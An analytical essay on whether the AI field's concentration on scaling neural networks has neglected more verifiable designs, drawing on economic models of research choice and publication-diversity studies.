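# Does the focus on scaling AI neglect more verifiable designs?

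## The claim and what it takes for it to be true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things like reason, plan and use language. Researchers have tried several basic designs since the 1950s, and one of them, the neural network, now underlies almost all leading systems. Developers have improved it mainly by scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. The strongest version of the critics' claim is that the focus on scaling has drawn money and people away from designs whose behaviour engineers could check or prove, and that those designs would have been easier to align, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

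Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, said in Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’* that venture capitalists only want to invest in large language models (the networks behind chatbots), and "There's no oxygen left for anything else." David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy, told the science writer Bennie Mols in 2023 that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "crowds everything else out." *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) supports the safety half of the claim, calling mathematical safety guarantees promising and underexplored.

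The best-known opponent, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten hand-built knowledge. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called hybrids of neural and symbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). But LeCun also criticizes today's systems. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites his view that they are not as smart as a house cat. So one can reject the critics' solution and still agree with much of what they say is wrong.

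### Neural networks and scaling

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. As the network processes training examples, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce errors. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large network can have trillions of them. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though nobody wrote a rule for either. This makes verification hard, because an engineer who wants to confirm that a driving network stops at red lights will find parameters instead of a line of code that makes it stop.

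Compute is the field's word for the computing power that goes into training or running a system. More of it helps in a surprisingly regular way. Researchers measure how wrong a network's predictions are with a number, the loss, and find that the loss L falls roughly as a power of the compute C:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the loss by about 0.89, and so would the next tenfold increase. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by slightly less, but the reduction is fairly predictable. Nguyen points out that developers can therefore predict the final loss before they commit to an expensive run, but also notes that researchers still dispute and revise the exact form of these laws. It is hard to think of a curve that would let an investor make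 the same kind of prediction about a rival design.

Scaling now includes more than bigger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer during use. Both count as scaling in the broad sense because they apply more compute to general learning methods. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

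### Symbolic AI, specifications and proof

Symbolic AI works with explicit statements and rules of logic. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984, now holds more than 25 million statements of common sense. Scientific American's examples include that daughters are children, that parents love their children and that people smile when they see someone they love. From these a program can deduce that seeing your daughter would make you smile, and a person can follow every step. But statements like these have endless exceptions, such as parents who do not love their children. Nguyen likewise describes symbolic AI as traceable but brittle outside carefully constrained settings.

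Neurosymbolic AI combines the two. For example, a neural network might recognise the objects in a picture while a logic program answers questions about how they relate to one another. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call it a family of frameworks, and its boundaries are unclear. They leave open whether a language model that can run Python code belongs in the same way as one connected to a logic solver. The definition matters to the dispute because a broad one would include systems the large companies already build, making the neglected alternative part of the mainstream, while a strict one would include very little of their work.

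Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, a traffic light controller at a crossroads might repeat six states in a fixed order: green for the first road and red for the second, amber for the first and red for the second, red for both, then the same three with the roads swapped. The specification is that at least one road always has a red light. Checking that each of the six states complies is enough to prove that the controller meets it. The proof assumes that the lamps show what the controller commands, so it doesn't cover a broken bulb.

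We can't prove that a car will drive safely across the same junction without a precise statement of what "safely" means. Danks used safe driving as an example of something we want but cannot define precisely, because what counts as safe depends on social norms, the weather and whatever suddenly happens on the road.

A precise statement can also be the wrong one. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that must read three images of digits. The only rule in its training is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule perfectly by reading every image as 0.

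### Four meanings of "verifiable"

People who call for verifiable AI have at least four things in mind.

The most demanding form of verification is a proof about the neural network itself. Such a proof might show that changing an image by less than a certain amount will never change the network's answer. It covers every input in the stated range, including untested ones. Nguyen reports that such methods remain difficult to scale to modern networks.

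A checker around the network requires much less. The network proposes an action, and a separate program compares it with a specification, then allows, repairs or blocks it. Researchers call such a checker a shield when it supervises an agent's actions. Marra and colleagues stress that shielding differs from rewarding good behaviour in training, which encourages compliance but does not guarantee it on the next input. However, a shield's guarantee depends on what the system perceives, so a self-driving car's shield may approve a turn if the cameras miss a cyclist.

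One can also verify what a network produces instead of the network itself. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, writes proofs in the formal language Lean, whose checker verifies each step. Similarly, a model can write a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification. A proof that passes the check can be trusted even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. But the guarantee covers only that proof or program, not anything else the model does.

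In the loosest sense, a design is verifiable if a person can read its reasoning. Readers can inspect the logical steps that a neurosymbolic system took from its symbols to its answer, but those steps don't show how the network arrived at the symbols. Marra and colleagues retell the case of a driving system that learns to represent pedestrians as red lights, since it has to stop for both. Its reasoning ("red light, therefore stop") seems sound until someone reuses the same concepts in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. Language models also write out readable intermediate steps, called chains of thought, but these are ordinary text with no proof behind them.

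Scaling conflicts more clearly with some of these meanings than with others. Proofs about the network get harder as networks grow, so critics who want such proofs can point to a real conflict. A shield or a proof checker can work with a network of any size, and a more capable network may well write more programs that pass the checker. Critics who want only these tools are asking for an addition to scaled systems, and it is less obvious that scaling crowds it out.

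### The five links

The claim is really a chain of five separate claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Research concentrates on scaling | Counts of papers by topic; figures for spending, compute and staff |
| Industry's incentives, and not only the method's merits, caused this | Economic models of how firms choose projects; comparisons of companies with universities |
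| Alternatives received less than they would otherwise have had | Their papers, money and people in absolute numbers, against an estimate of what would have happened without the boom; similar episodes in other sciences |
| With more support, they would have become competitive | Head-to-head experiments; the record of programmes that did fund them; researchers' own judgements |
| They would be easier to align | What verifiers can prove today; whether anyone can write the specifications that matter |

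All five have to hold for the strong version to be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. A practical decision may need fewer of them. A government deciding whether to fund verifiable AI can ignore what caused the concentration, and if it wants the AI for railway signals, it may not care whether the alternatives match a chatbot.

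Concentration is the easiest link to measure, but its cause is much harder to establish. Firms adopt methods that work, and they put more work into methods they profit from, so it is hard to tell from concentration alone whether a method spread because of its merit or because of firms' incentives. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) found that company research was less varied than other AI research, but acknowledged that a descriptive study like theirs cannot show what effect the companies had on the field.

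Sutton's argument is about competitiveness. In chess, methods based on human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton says that each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but then progress plateaued. If that is the general rule, more funding for the alternatives would only have prolonged the plateau.

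Critics reply that Stockfish, the best chess program today, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Sutton names search, along with learning, as one of the two methods that scale. But it does show that Sutton contrasts human knowledge with computation, not unverifiable designs with verifiable ones. Logic solvers also perform search, and Marra and colleagues note that these solvers handle problems with millions of variables. Sutton's history is evidence against systems like Cyc, but much weaker evidence against a verifiable design that puts extra compute to good use. It has no bearing on alignment, since all the examples concern performance.

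Belle and Marcus, who advocate neurosymbolic AI, think it is probably necessary for trustworthy systems but not a complete solution to alignment. They concede that a network may violate the rules its designers built into its training, and that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

### Why a smaller share is not yet crowding out

The link that people most often take for granted is the one about what the alternatives lost. Crowding out means that one line of research leaves another with less money, fewer people or less attention than it would otherwise have had. Falling shares are the usual evidence for it, and they are poor evidence. Suppose a field grows from 100 papers a year to 1,000:

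| Topic | Papers before | Share before | Papers after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 60 | 60% | 900 | 90% |
| Symbolic AI | 30 | 30% | 50 | 5% |
| Formal verification | 10 | 10% | 50 | 5% |

Symbolic AI has fallen from 30% of the field to 5%, but its papers have risen from 30 to 50. Formal verification has lost half its share but has five times as many papers. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, rises from 0.46 to about 0.82. These figures are correct, but they don't show whether anyone lost anything. Klinger and colleagues similarly acknowledge that some of their own measures are relative and may understate the range of ideas in a growing community.

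Growth on this scale is realistic. Five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). (One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the true increase is a little under tenfold.)

To show crowding out, one has to establish what would have happened without the boom. If symbolic AI would have reached 80 papers, the boom reduced the total by 30. If it would have reached only 40, the boom added 10, perhaps because some of the students who came for neural networks moved into logic. The table is compatible with both. For the same reason, a rising number of papers does not disprove crowding out. Scientific American reports that papers on neurosymbolic AI have increased steeply since about 2021, which conflicts with a literal reading of Marcus's remark about oxygen, but they might have increased faster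 without the boom.

Much depends on where the extra resources came from. New investors and new students can expand one topic without taking anything from the others. Experienced researchers and advanced chips are scarcer, and a company that hires a verification specialist to work on language models takes that person away from other work. Paper counts are a crude way to detect such losses, since a topic can gain papers while losing the people and machines it needs for its more ambitious projects. Marra and colleagues, who work on neurosymbolic AI, say that competing directly with industry on applications looks difficult in most cases because private companies have so much more data and compute.

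## Economic theory: when firms back too few approaches

A firm that finds a good approach its rivals have missed can make a lot of money, so it isn't obvious why competing firms would neglect one. Nobody can observe what AI research would have looked like without the boom in neural networks, but economists have built general models of how firms choose what to work on, and can compare those choices with what would be best for society. Five of these models predict that firms choose badly. The predicted mistake differs between models, and in one of them it can be right for every firm to work on the same thing.

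### Increasing returns and lock-in

W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) models how people adopt technologies rather than how they invent them. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies improve with use because people learn from experience with them. Nobody owns either technology. Apart from the adopter's own preference, the payoff from a technology depends only on how many people have already adopted it.

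Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives numbers for a later version of the model. At the start, people who prefer A get a value of 10 from it and 8 from B, and for the others it is the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value. At first everyone chooses their favourite, so A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each adoption. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, it is worth more even to people who prefer B, so everyone chooses A from then on. Luck matters a great deal. If A happens to get 10 adoptions ahead early on, it has about a three-in-four chance of taking the whole market.

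In that example neither technology is better overall. In another of Arthur's examples, the market ends up with the worse technology, even though all adopters have the same preferences. A's payoff is 10 for the first adopter and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so nobody ever adopts B, although its payoff would have exceeded A's after 30 adoptions. If the payoffs rise in a straight line, a hundred adopters of A get a total payoff of 1,495, and a hundred adopters of B would have got 1,885. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo this kind of lock-in, because a small subsidy changes nobody's choice and a large one may just drive out the other technology.

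Neural networks plausibly have increasing returns. As more people use them, demand for suitable chips grows, more free software is written and more graduates learn to use both, which makes the next project cheaper. However, Arthur found that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. They can also share one if they suit different users. The spinning mule was older and less efficient than the ring frame but could handle more grades of cotton, and it kept part of the market until the 1920s. Formal verification might survive in the same way in fields like chip design, where a proof is worth paying for.

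The main objection to lock-in stories comes from the economists Liebowitz and Margolis. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they separate three situations that people tend to lump together. An early choice may have lasting effects and do no harm. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or people may end up with the worse technology even though someone knew, or could have found out, that a better one was worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the last as a market failure, and they doubt it is common, because anyone who knows about the better technology can profit from that knowledge.

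Arthur's own example shows how strong this objection can be. If someone owned B, they could pay the first adopter 6 to make up for B's lower payoff, the second 5.70, and so on. After twenty adopters they would have spent 63, and B would no longer need a subsidy. The next eighty adopters would together earn 948 more from B than if each had been the first to take A, and the owner could charge them for some of that gain.

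Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the famous cases. They found that the VHS video format was technically very similar to Betamax, its supposedly superior rival, and that VHS won because its tapes ran longer. According to Puffert, they also cited ergonomic studies in which the Dvorak keyboard was at most 2% to 6% more efficient than the standard QWERTY layout.

Puffert replies that people rarely have this kind of foresight about new technologies. Adopters may choose A because they mistakenly expect it to stay ahead. The economic historian Paul David argued that lock-in can happen before anyone knows the payoffs. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that bad luck rather than inefficiency. Puffert thinks the two sides have partly argued about different questions, since market failure was never the main concern of the people who wrote about lock-in.

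An owner seems unlikely to subsidise the early years of logic programming or neurosymbolic AI, because anyone can use the published ideas behind them. An investor who paid to develop those ideas could not easily charge the competitors who came later. But a company can own a trained system or a verification tool, and AI investors are used to losing money for years on things they believe in. If few of them have invested heavily in verifiable designs, they may expect those designs to fail. The reply about foresight doesn't help the critics much, because if investors can't tell which technology would be better in the long run, a government may not be able to either.

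### Races and crowds

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) examines whether two firms pursuing the same invention will try sufficiently different approaches. In the model, society benefits only from the better of the two results, since making the same discovery twice adds nothing. The winner takes the whole reward, which equals the value to society. The more alike two projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more.

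They found that the firms choose projects that are too similar. When a firm tries something different, one firm is more likely to succeed where the other fails. That is good for society, but if the rival is the one that succeeds, the rival gets the reward.

In a made-up example, a prize is worth 100 and one firm is using the usual approach, which has a 50% chance of working. If a second firm uses the same approach, both will succeed or fail together and split any prize, so the second firm can expect 25. If it tries an unrelated approach with a 30% chance of working, it has a 15% chance of winning alone and a 15% chance of sharing the prize, so it can expect 22.5. The second firm does better by copying, even though trying the other approach would raise the chance that at least one firm succeeds from 50% to 65%.

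Dasgupta and Maskin thought this applied to academics too, because scientists compete to be first. If they are right, moving research from companies to universities would not necessarily make it more varied.

Their other results support the critics less well. Firms in the model also spend too much and in many cases take too much risk, whereas critics of scaling tend to complain that companies are too cautious to try unusual designs. The result about similarity also depends on the details of the model. In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) also studied a winner-take-all race, and found that similarity did not matter in itself to the firms or to society. In Letina's model (*The road not taken*, 2016), stronger competition leads firms to develop a wider variety of projects, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. If AI companies behave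 like Letina's firms, the worry should be too few competitors rather than too much racing.

Firms also choose which problems to work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, assumed a fixed number of researchers and a set of problems whose values everyone knows. Whoever solves a problem receives its full value to society. Doubling the number of researchers on a problem less than doubles the chance of solving it. Someone who joins a crowded problem has the same chance of winning the reward as everyone else working on it, but that chance comes partly from reducing theirs. As a result, researchers keep joining the most promising problems even after they would be more useful elsewhere.

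In their example, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem in a period, and two working together have a 1/2 chance. If both start on the valuable problem, the expected total value over the two periods is 2.50. If they start on different problems, it is about 2.55. But if one starts on the valuable problem, the other can expect 1.25 by joining and only about 0.90 by starting on the lesser one. Both therefore start on the valuable problem, and society loses about 2% of the value it could have expected had they started on different problems.

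The losses can be much larger in other versions of the model. When researchers stay on one problem for good, the best allocation produces up to about 20% more value than the market does. When new problems keep arriving and moving between them has a cost, the market achieves only 28% of the best possible value, or 17% if the cost is very low, according to a rough calculation based on estimates of patent values. Yet if moving costs nothing and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the market can achieve the best possible value. A small change in the assumptions can therefore move the estimated loss from over 80% to zero, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about AI.

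Crowding out also depends on the assumption that the number of researchers is fixed. If new researchers were in unlimited supply, Hopenhayn and Squintani note, one area's growth would have no effect on the others. They expect their results to hold between these extremes, and AI is presumably there, since it has attracted many new people but experienced researchers are still scarce. Their definition of a hot area includes easy problems as well as valuable ones, and scaling has at least been unusually predictable. However, the neglected areas in this model are the less promising ones. The model could therefore explain why verifiable AI gets too little attention even if scaling is the better bet, but it gives no reason to favor verifiable AI over scaling.

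Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two ways in which firms choose the wrong projects. Firms race to make easy inventions before their rivals do, even when harder ones would be more valuable. They also prefer difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani, this model assumes that researchers can switch projects without loss and don't duplicate effort. In that case everyone should work on the most valuable project, finish it, and then move on to the next. The mistake is concentrating on the wrong project, rather than concentrating at all, and a count of papers per topic could not detect it.

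This problem is also hard to correct. Bryan and Lemus show that a good policy would have to depend on the properties of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes don't do this. In an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2017) quoted, they wrote that such policies may even be worse than doing nothing. A government that wanted to reward verifiable AI on this basis would need to estimate the value of systems that nobody has built.

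### Work that pays off too late

The model closest to the critics' complaint is in the economist Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011). In it, technologies improve step by step, and an inventor earns money from a step only until someone else makes a better one. People use a dominant technology now and will want an alternative only if circumstances change. By the time people want the alternative, others have probably built on any improvement made today and taken most of the profit. Firms therefore do too little work on alternatives, and the economy grows more slowly than it could. Acemoglu thought that researchers with unusual interests or beliefs could partly make up for this, because they might work on an alternative even when it doesn't pay.

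In an example with invented numbers, work on the dominant design is worth 10, both to the firm and to society. Work on the alternative is worth 100 if the dominant design fails and nothing otherwise, but the firm keeps only a quarter of that because others improve on its work first. If the dominant design has a 20% chance of failing, the alternative is worth 20 to society and 5 to the firm on average. The firm therefore works on the dominant design, even though the alternative is worth twice as much to society.

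| Chance that the dominant design fails | Alternative's value to the firm | Alternative's value to society | Firm's choice | Best choice for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 | 5 | Dominant | Dominant |
| 20% | 5 | 20 | Dominant | Alternative |
| 50% | 12.5 | 50 | Alternative | Alternative |

With these numbers, society should want work on the alternative once the chance that scaling fails is above 10%, but firms will do it only above 40%, because the inventor would keep only a quarter of the alternative's value. If the chance is 5%, concentrating on scaling is right even though the inventor's share is still a quarter. Most of the estimates people disagree over could lie between 10% and 40%.

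The 100 also has to be the benefit of working on the alternative in advance, not the full value of having it. If researchers could wait until scaling failed and then catch up quickly, early work might be worth only 10 if scaling failed, or 2 on average at a 20% chance of failure. Critics therefore need to show that verifiable designs take a long time to develop, or that the necessary expertise would disappear in the meantime. This seems plausible for a field that depends on a few specialists, but in the model it is only an assumption.

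Safety can widen the gap. Suppose the alternative would also prevent harm worth 50 to people who neither build nor buy the system. At a 20% chance of failure, its value to society rises from 20 to 30, while the firm still gets 5. The work is now worthwhile for society once the chance of failure is above about 7%. Acemoglu's 2023 lecture *Distorted Innovation* presents a more general model in which such effects on third parties can systematically distort the direction of innovation, along with rough estimates from several fields. If courts made developers pay for the harm their systems cause, the firm would also take some of that 50 into account. This all assumes that the alternative is safer.

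### Did scaling win on merit?

None of these models explains why neural networks became the dominant design in AI. Sutton argues that they made better use of growing computing power. He adds that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, although far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. So they build into their systems knowledge that faster computers soon make unnecessary. On this view, a field concentrates on a few approaches mostly because it has learned which methods work.

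The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued instead, in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had many of the key ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. In 2012 Google researchers used 1,000 machines to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

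The hardware advantage Hooker describes can reinforce itself, as in Arthur's argument. Once neural networks had won, companies started to design chips specifically for them, which put other methods at a further disadvantage. Sutton and Hooker could both be partly right, since neural networks may have won on merit and then gained a larger lead than their merits justified.

The scaling formula, L = a × C^(−b), suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Running a method on a chip at a tenth of the normal speed has the same effect as dividing the compute C by ten. With b at 0.05, this raises the loss L by about 12%, however much compute is added. But if the method itself makes poorer use of compute, its b is smaller and it falls further behind as compute grows. A millionfold increase in compute would halve the loss for a method with a b of 0.05, but reduce it by only a third for one with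 a b of 0.03.

To decide between Hooker and Sutton, one would measure how quickly an alternative improves with compute on hardware that suits it. If it improves as fast as neural networks but from a worse starting point, that supports Hooker, and if it keeps falling behind, that supports Sutton. The experiment would be expensive, and many symbolic systems have no single measure of error to plot against compute.

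Symbolic AI had a rough version of the test in the 1980s, when several companies sold computers designed for Lisp, then a leading programming language in the field. Cheaper general-purpose machines overtook these computers within about a decade. Symbolic AI had its own hardware for a while and still didn't pull ahead. But its programs at the time relied heavily on handwritten rules, which Sutton would expect to plateau on any chip, so this is weak evidence about newer designs that learn.

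Whether verification and symbolic methods run well on current chips depends on the method. Graphics chips are fast when thousands of small processors do the same arithmetic on neighbouring data. A typical logic solver guesses a value, follows the consequences through scattered parts of memory and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. This work is poorly suited to graphics chips, and most leading solvers still run on ordinary processors. Some methods for verifying neural networks run well on graphics chips because they push ranges of numbers through the layers, using much the same arithmetic as the network itself. A language model that writes proofs also runs on graphics chips, while the program that checks the proofs can use an ordinary processor. Hooker's argument is therefore most relevant to designs that do most of their reasoning in a solver, and much less relevant to a checker around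 a neural network or a network that produces proofs.

### What theory leaves open

These models give good reasons why firms might neglect an alternative, but we can't use them to estimate how much AI firms neglect one. Nobody has fitted any of the five to AI, and the most important inputs are hard to measure: how much of an invention's value its inventor keeps, how easily researchers move between areas, and how likely scaling is to fail. The losses in Hopenhayn and Squintani's paper alone range from about 2% to over 80%. Studies of other fields can narrow this down somewhat, but a figure for nuclear reactors or cancer drugs may not apply to AI.

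Theory also can't establish whether a particular alternative is worth keeping. In the example above, the answer changed when the chance of failure went from 20% to 5%, and either estimate could be reasonable for scaling. The value of 100 is just as uncertain, because a verifiable design that works only on small problems might be worth very little even if scaling failed. A model of firms' incentives contains no information about that value.

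Even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether firms backed too few approaches. Arthur suggested that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars because of a small, temporary lead in the late 1890s. He cited a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam engine system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. This is some evidence that steam was worth trying for longer, but developing both would not have been worth the cost if steam cars had only matched petrol cars.

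## Publication records: has AI research become narrower?

AI research grew more varied when the neural network boom began around 2012, but stopped diversifying in about 2017. Symbolic topics now make up a smaller share of AI research, while AI makes up a growing share of computer science. However, the number of papers on several rival methods stayed roughly level during the boom, and papers on neurosymbolic AI have multiplied. Publication records are therefore fairly good evidence that research has concentrated, but weak evidence that this has harmed the alternatives.

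### Topics in AI papers

Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, usually before peer review. To find the AI papers, they started with those filed under artificial intelligence, neural computing or machine learning. They listed terms typical of these papers, such as "reinforcement learning", and added papers from other categories that used those terms unusually often. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an OECD essay about the study, reports that this produced about 100,000 AI papers. Researchers posted 94% of them after 2012, so we can't learn much from them about the decades when symbolic AI led the field.

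A program then grouped words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. It found 750 groups, or topics. Klinger and colleagues discarded 193, mostly strings of generic words. The rest include recommendation systems, medical scans and automated theorem proving. A paper can belong to several topics to different degrees.

They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly the papers spread over the topics, and one version of it uses the sum of squared shares. Weitzman's measure adds up how different the topics are from each other and takes no account of their size, so a topic with ten papers can matter as much as one with ten thousand. The Rao-Stirling index combines size and difference:

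D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which ranges from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they have nothing in common. The sum counts each pair of topics twice, once in each order. Klinger and colleagues treat two topics as close if they often occur in the same papers. If all distances between different topics are 1, D is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics.

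For three topics with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, all at a distance of 1 from each other, the index is 2 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.54. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, it falls to 0.185. These are the shares before and after the growth in the earlier example, where the field went from 100 papers to 1,000 and no topic lost a paper. The index is also lower when topics are more similar. If the two smaller topics were nearly the same subject, with a distance of 0.2 between them, the first figure would be 0.49.

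On the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different method of finding AI papers, with a different program for identifying topics, and with equal numbers of papers from each year. The pattern was broadly the same, although some versions ended in a decline. Klinger and colleagues consider this consistent with a narrowing. That seems a little strong, since AI research was still more diverse in 2020 than in 2012 on the balance and Rao-Stirling measures.

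Most of these topics are subjects rather than designs, which is a bigger problem for testing the critics' claim. The neural computing category lost share during the neural network boom, and Klinger and colleagues think this was because much of the work on neural networks took place in application areas such as computer vision and language. If researchers went from applying a dozen methods to a few problems to applying only neural networks to a hundred, thematic diversity would rise even though the diversity of designs had collapsed. This may explain some of the rise after 2012, since it coincided with the spread of deep learning into new settings.

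The trends for particular categories are more relevant to the critics' argument. Topics typical of the artificial intelligence category, which are mostly symbolic, lost share. Statistical methods other than deep learning also lost a little, especially from the mid-2010s, while computer vision and language gained. Because these are shares, a topic could lose ground even if the number of papers on it grew.

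### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues compared 1,000 randomly chosen papers with a company author to 1,000 without, all from after 2015, and repeated this 30 times with new random samples. Equal samples matter because a larger collection usually covers more topics. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about recommendation systems, advertising and graphics chips, and less about symbolic techniques. Researchers elsewhere wrote relatively more about medical scans, health care, law and ethics.

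This is good evidence that company research is narrower, but only part of the difference concerns designs. Some of it concerns applications, since an advertising company has little reason to study MRI scans, whichever kind of AI it prefers.

Klinger and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how diversity differs between companies and other organisations that publish equally many papers in the same year. It covers 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, from 2018 to 2020, and produces 18 estimates of the company effect. All 18 have at least one star, which economists use to mark estimates that chance alone would rarely produce, but only seven qualify for one. The most lenient star level requires an estimate to be at least about 1.65 times its standard error, a ratio known as the t-value. Only five estimates reach the usual standard of 1.96. One starred estimate has a t-value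 of −0.15, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and three of the 18 suggest that companies are more diverse than the other organisations.

The company effect is also hard to interpret in half of these estimates, which come from versions of the regression that give each organisation its own baseline. A company in 2018 is still a company in 2020, so its baseline should already absorb any lasting difference between companies and universities. Of the nine estimates without these baselines, two pass the usual test. The comparison of random samples is much better evidence than the regression.

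The baselines are still useful for comparing individual organisations. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest, as were Google and Microsoft. The margins of error are wide, but the result fits Dasgupta and Maskin's expectation that academics who compete to be first will also crowd into similar projects. It also suggests that giving leading universities a lot of government money might not make AI research much more varied. These universities often work with companies, and may have adopted the companies' interests or worked with them because they already shared those interests.

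Companies may influence the field beyond the papers they publish themselves. Papers with a company author had 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. After Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic, year and number of institutions, company papers still had about twice as many. This could mean that companies set the agenda for others, that their papers were better, or that people cited them for the software that came with them.

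### Computer science since 2017

The data from Klinger and colleagues end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million English-language papers from all areas of computer science between 1990 and 2025. They picked ten keywords from each abstract, choosing words common in it but rare in other abstracts from the same year. Then they counted how many papers had each keyword and used these counts to calculate the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all occurrences.

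The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. The rise began the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The rise also appeared when Lu and colleagues picked five or fifteen keywords per paper. Citations became more unequal too, and their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. Klinger and colleagues also found a change around 2017, using different papers and a different method, so neither result is likely to be an accident of method.

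But a field can become more unequal without becoming narrower. Suppose a field has five topics with 20 papers each, and then five new topics appear with two papers each. The field now has twice as many topics and none of the old ones has shrunk, yet the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.41. The Rao-Stirling index, with all distances between topics set to 1, rises slightly.

| Papers per topic | Rao-Stirling index (higher means more diverse) | Gini coefficient (higher means more unequal) |
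|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 900, 50, 50 | 0.185 | 0.57 |
| Five topics with 20 each | 0.80 | 0 |
| The same five, plus five new topics with 2 each | 0.83 | 0.41 |

A higher Gini coefficient for keywords could therefore come from a few terms taking over, from many new and still rare terms, or from both.

Keywords are also a rough guide to what researchers do. A paper that joins a neural network to a logic solver may have nearly the same keywords as one that uses the network alone. If researchers started using the same fashionable words for varied work, inequality in keyword use would rise even though the work hadn't changed. A keyword count measures how concentrated the vocabulary is, but not which designs people built or whether those designs were verifiable.

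The study also covers all of computer science, and AI's share of the papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. This rise alone would make AI terms more common and could raise keyword inequality, even if AI research had not become narrower. The study does show a concentration on AI, but its definition of AI includes symbolic work, such as research on logic, planning and the semantic web (an effort to make web pages machine-readable through explicit concepts and relations).

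Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers, assigning each one every year to AI, systems or theory, according to where most of their papers were. Of 918,862 switches between these fields, 53.81% ended in AI. A figure near 50% would be compatible with nobody moving for good, because someone who goes back and forth between AI and systems makes one switch into AI for every switch out. But 53.81% means there were at least 70,000 more switches into AI than out of it over the whole period, and AI had a net gain in every year.

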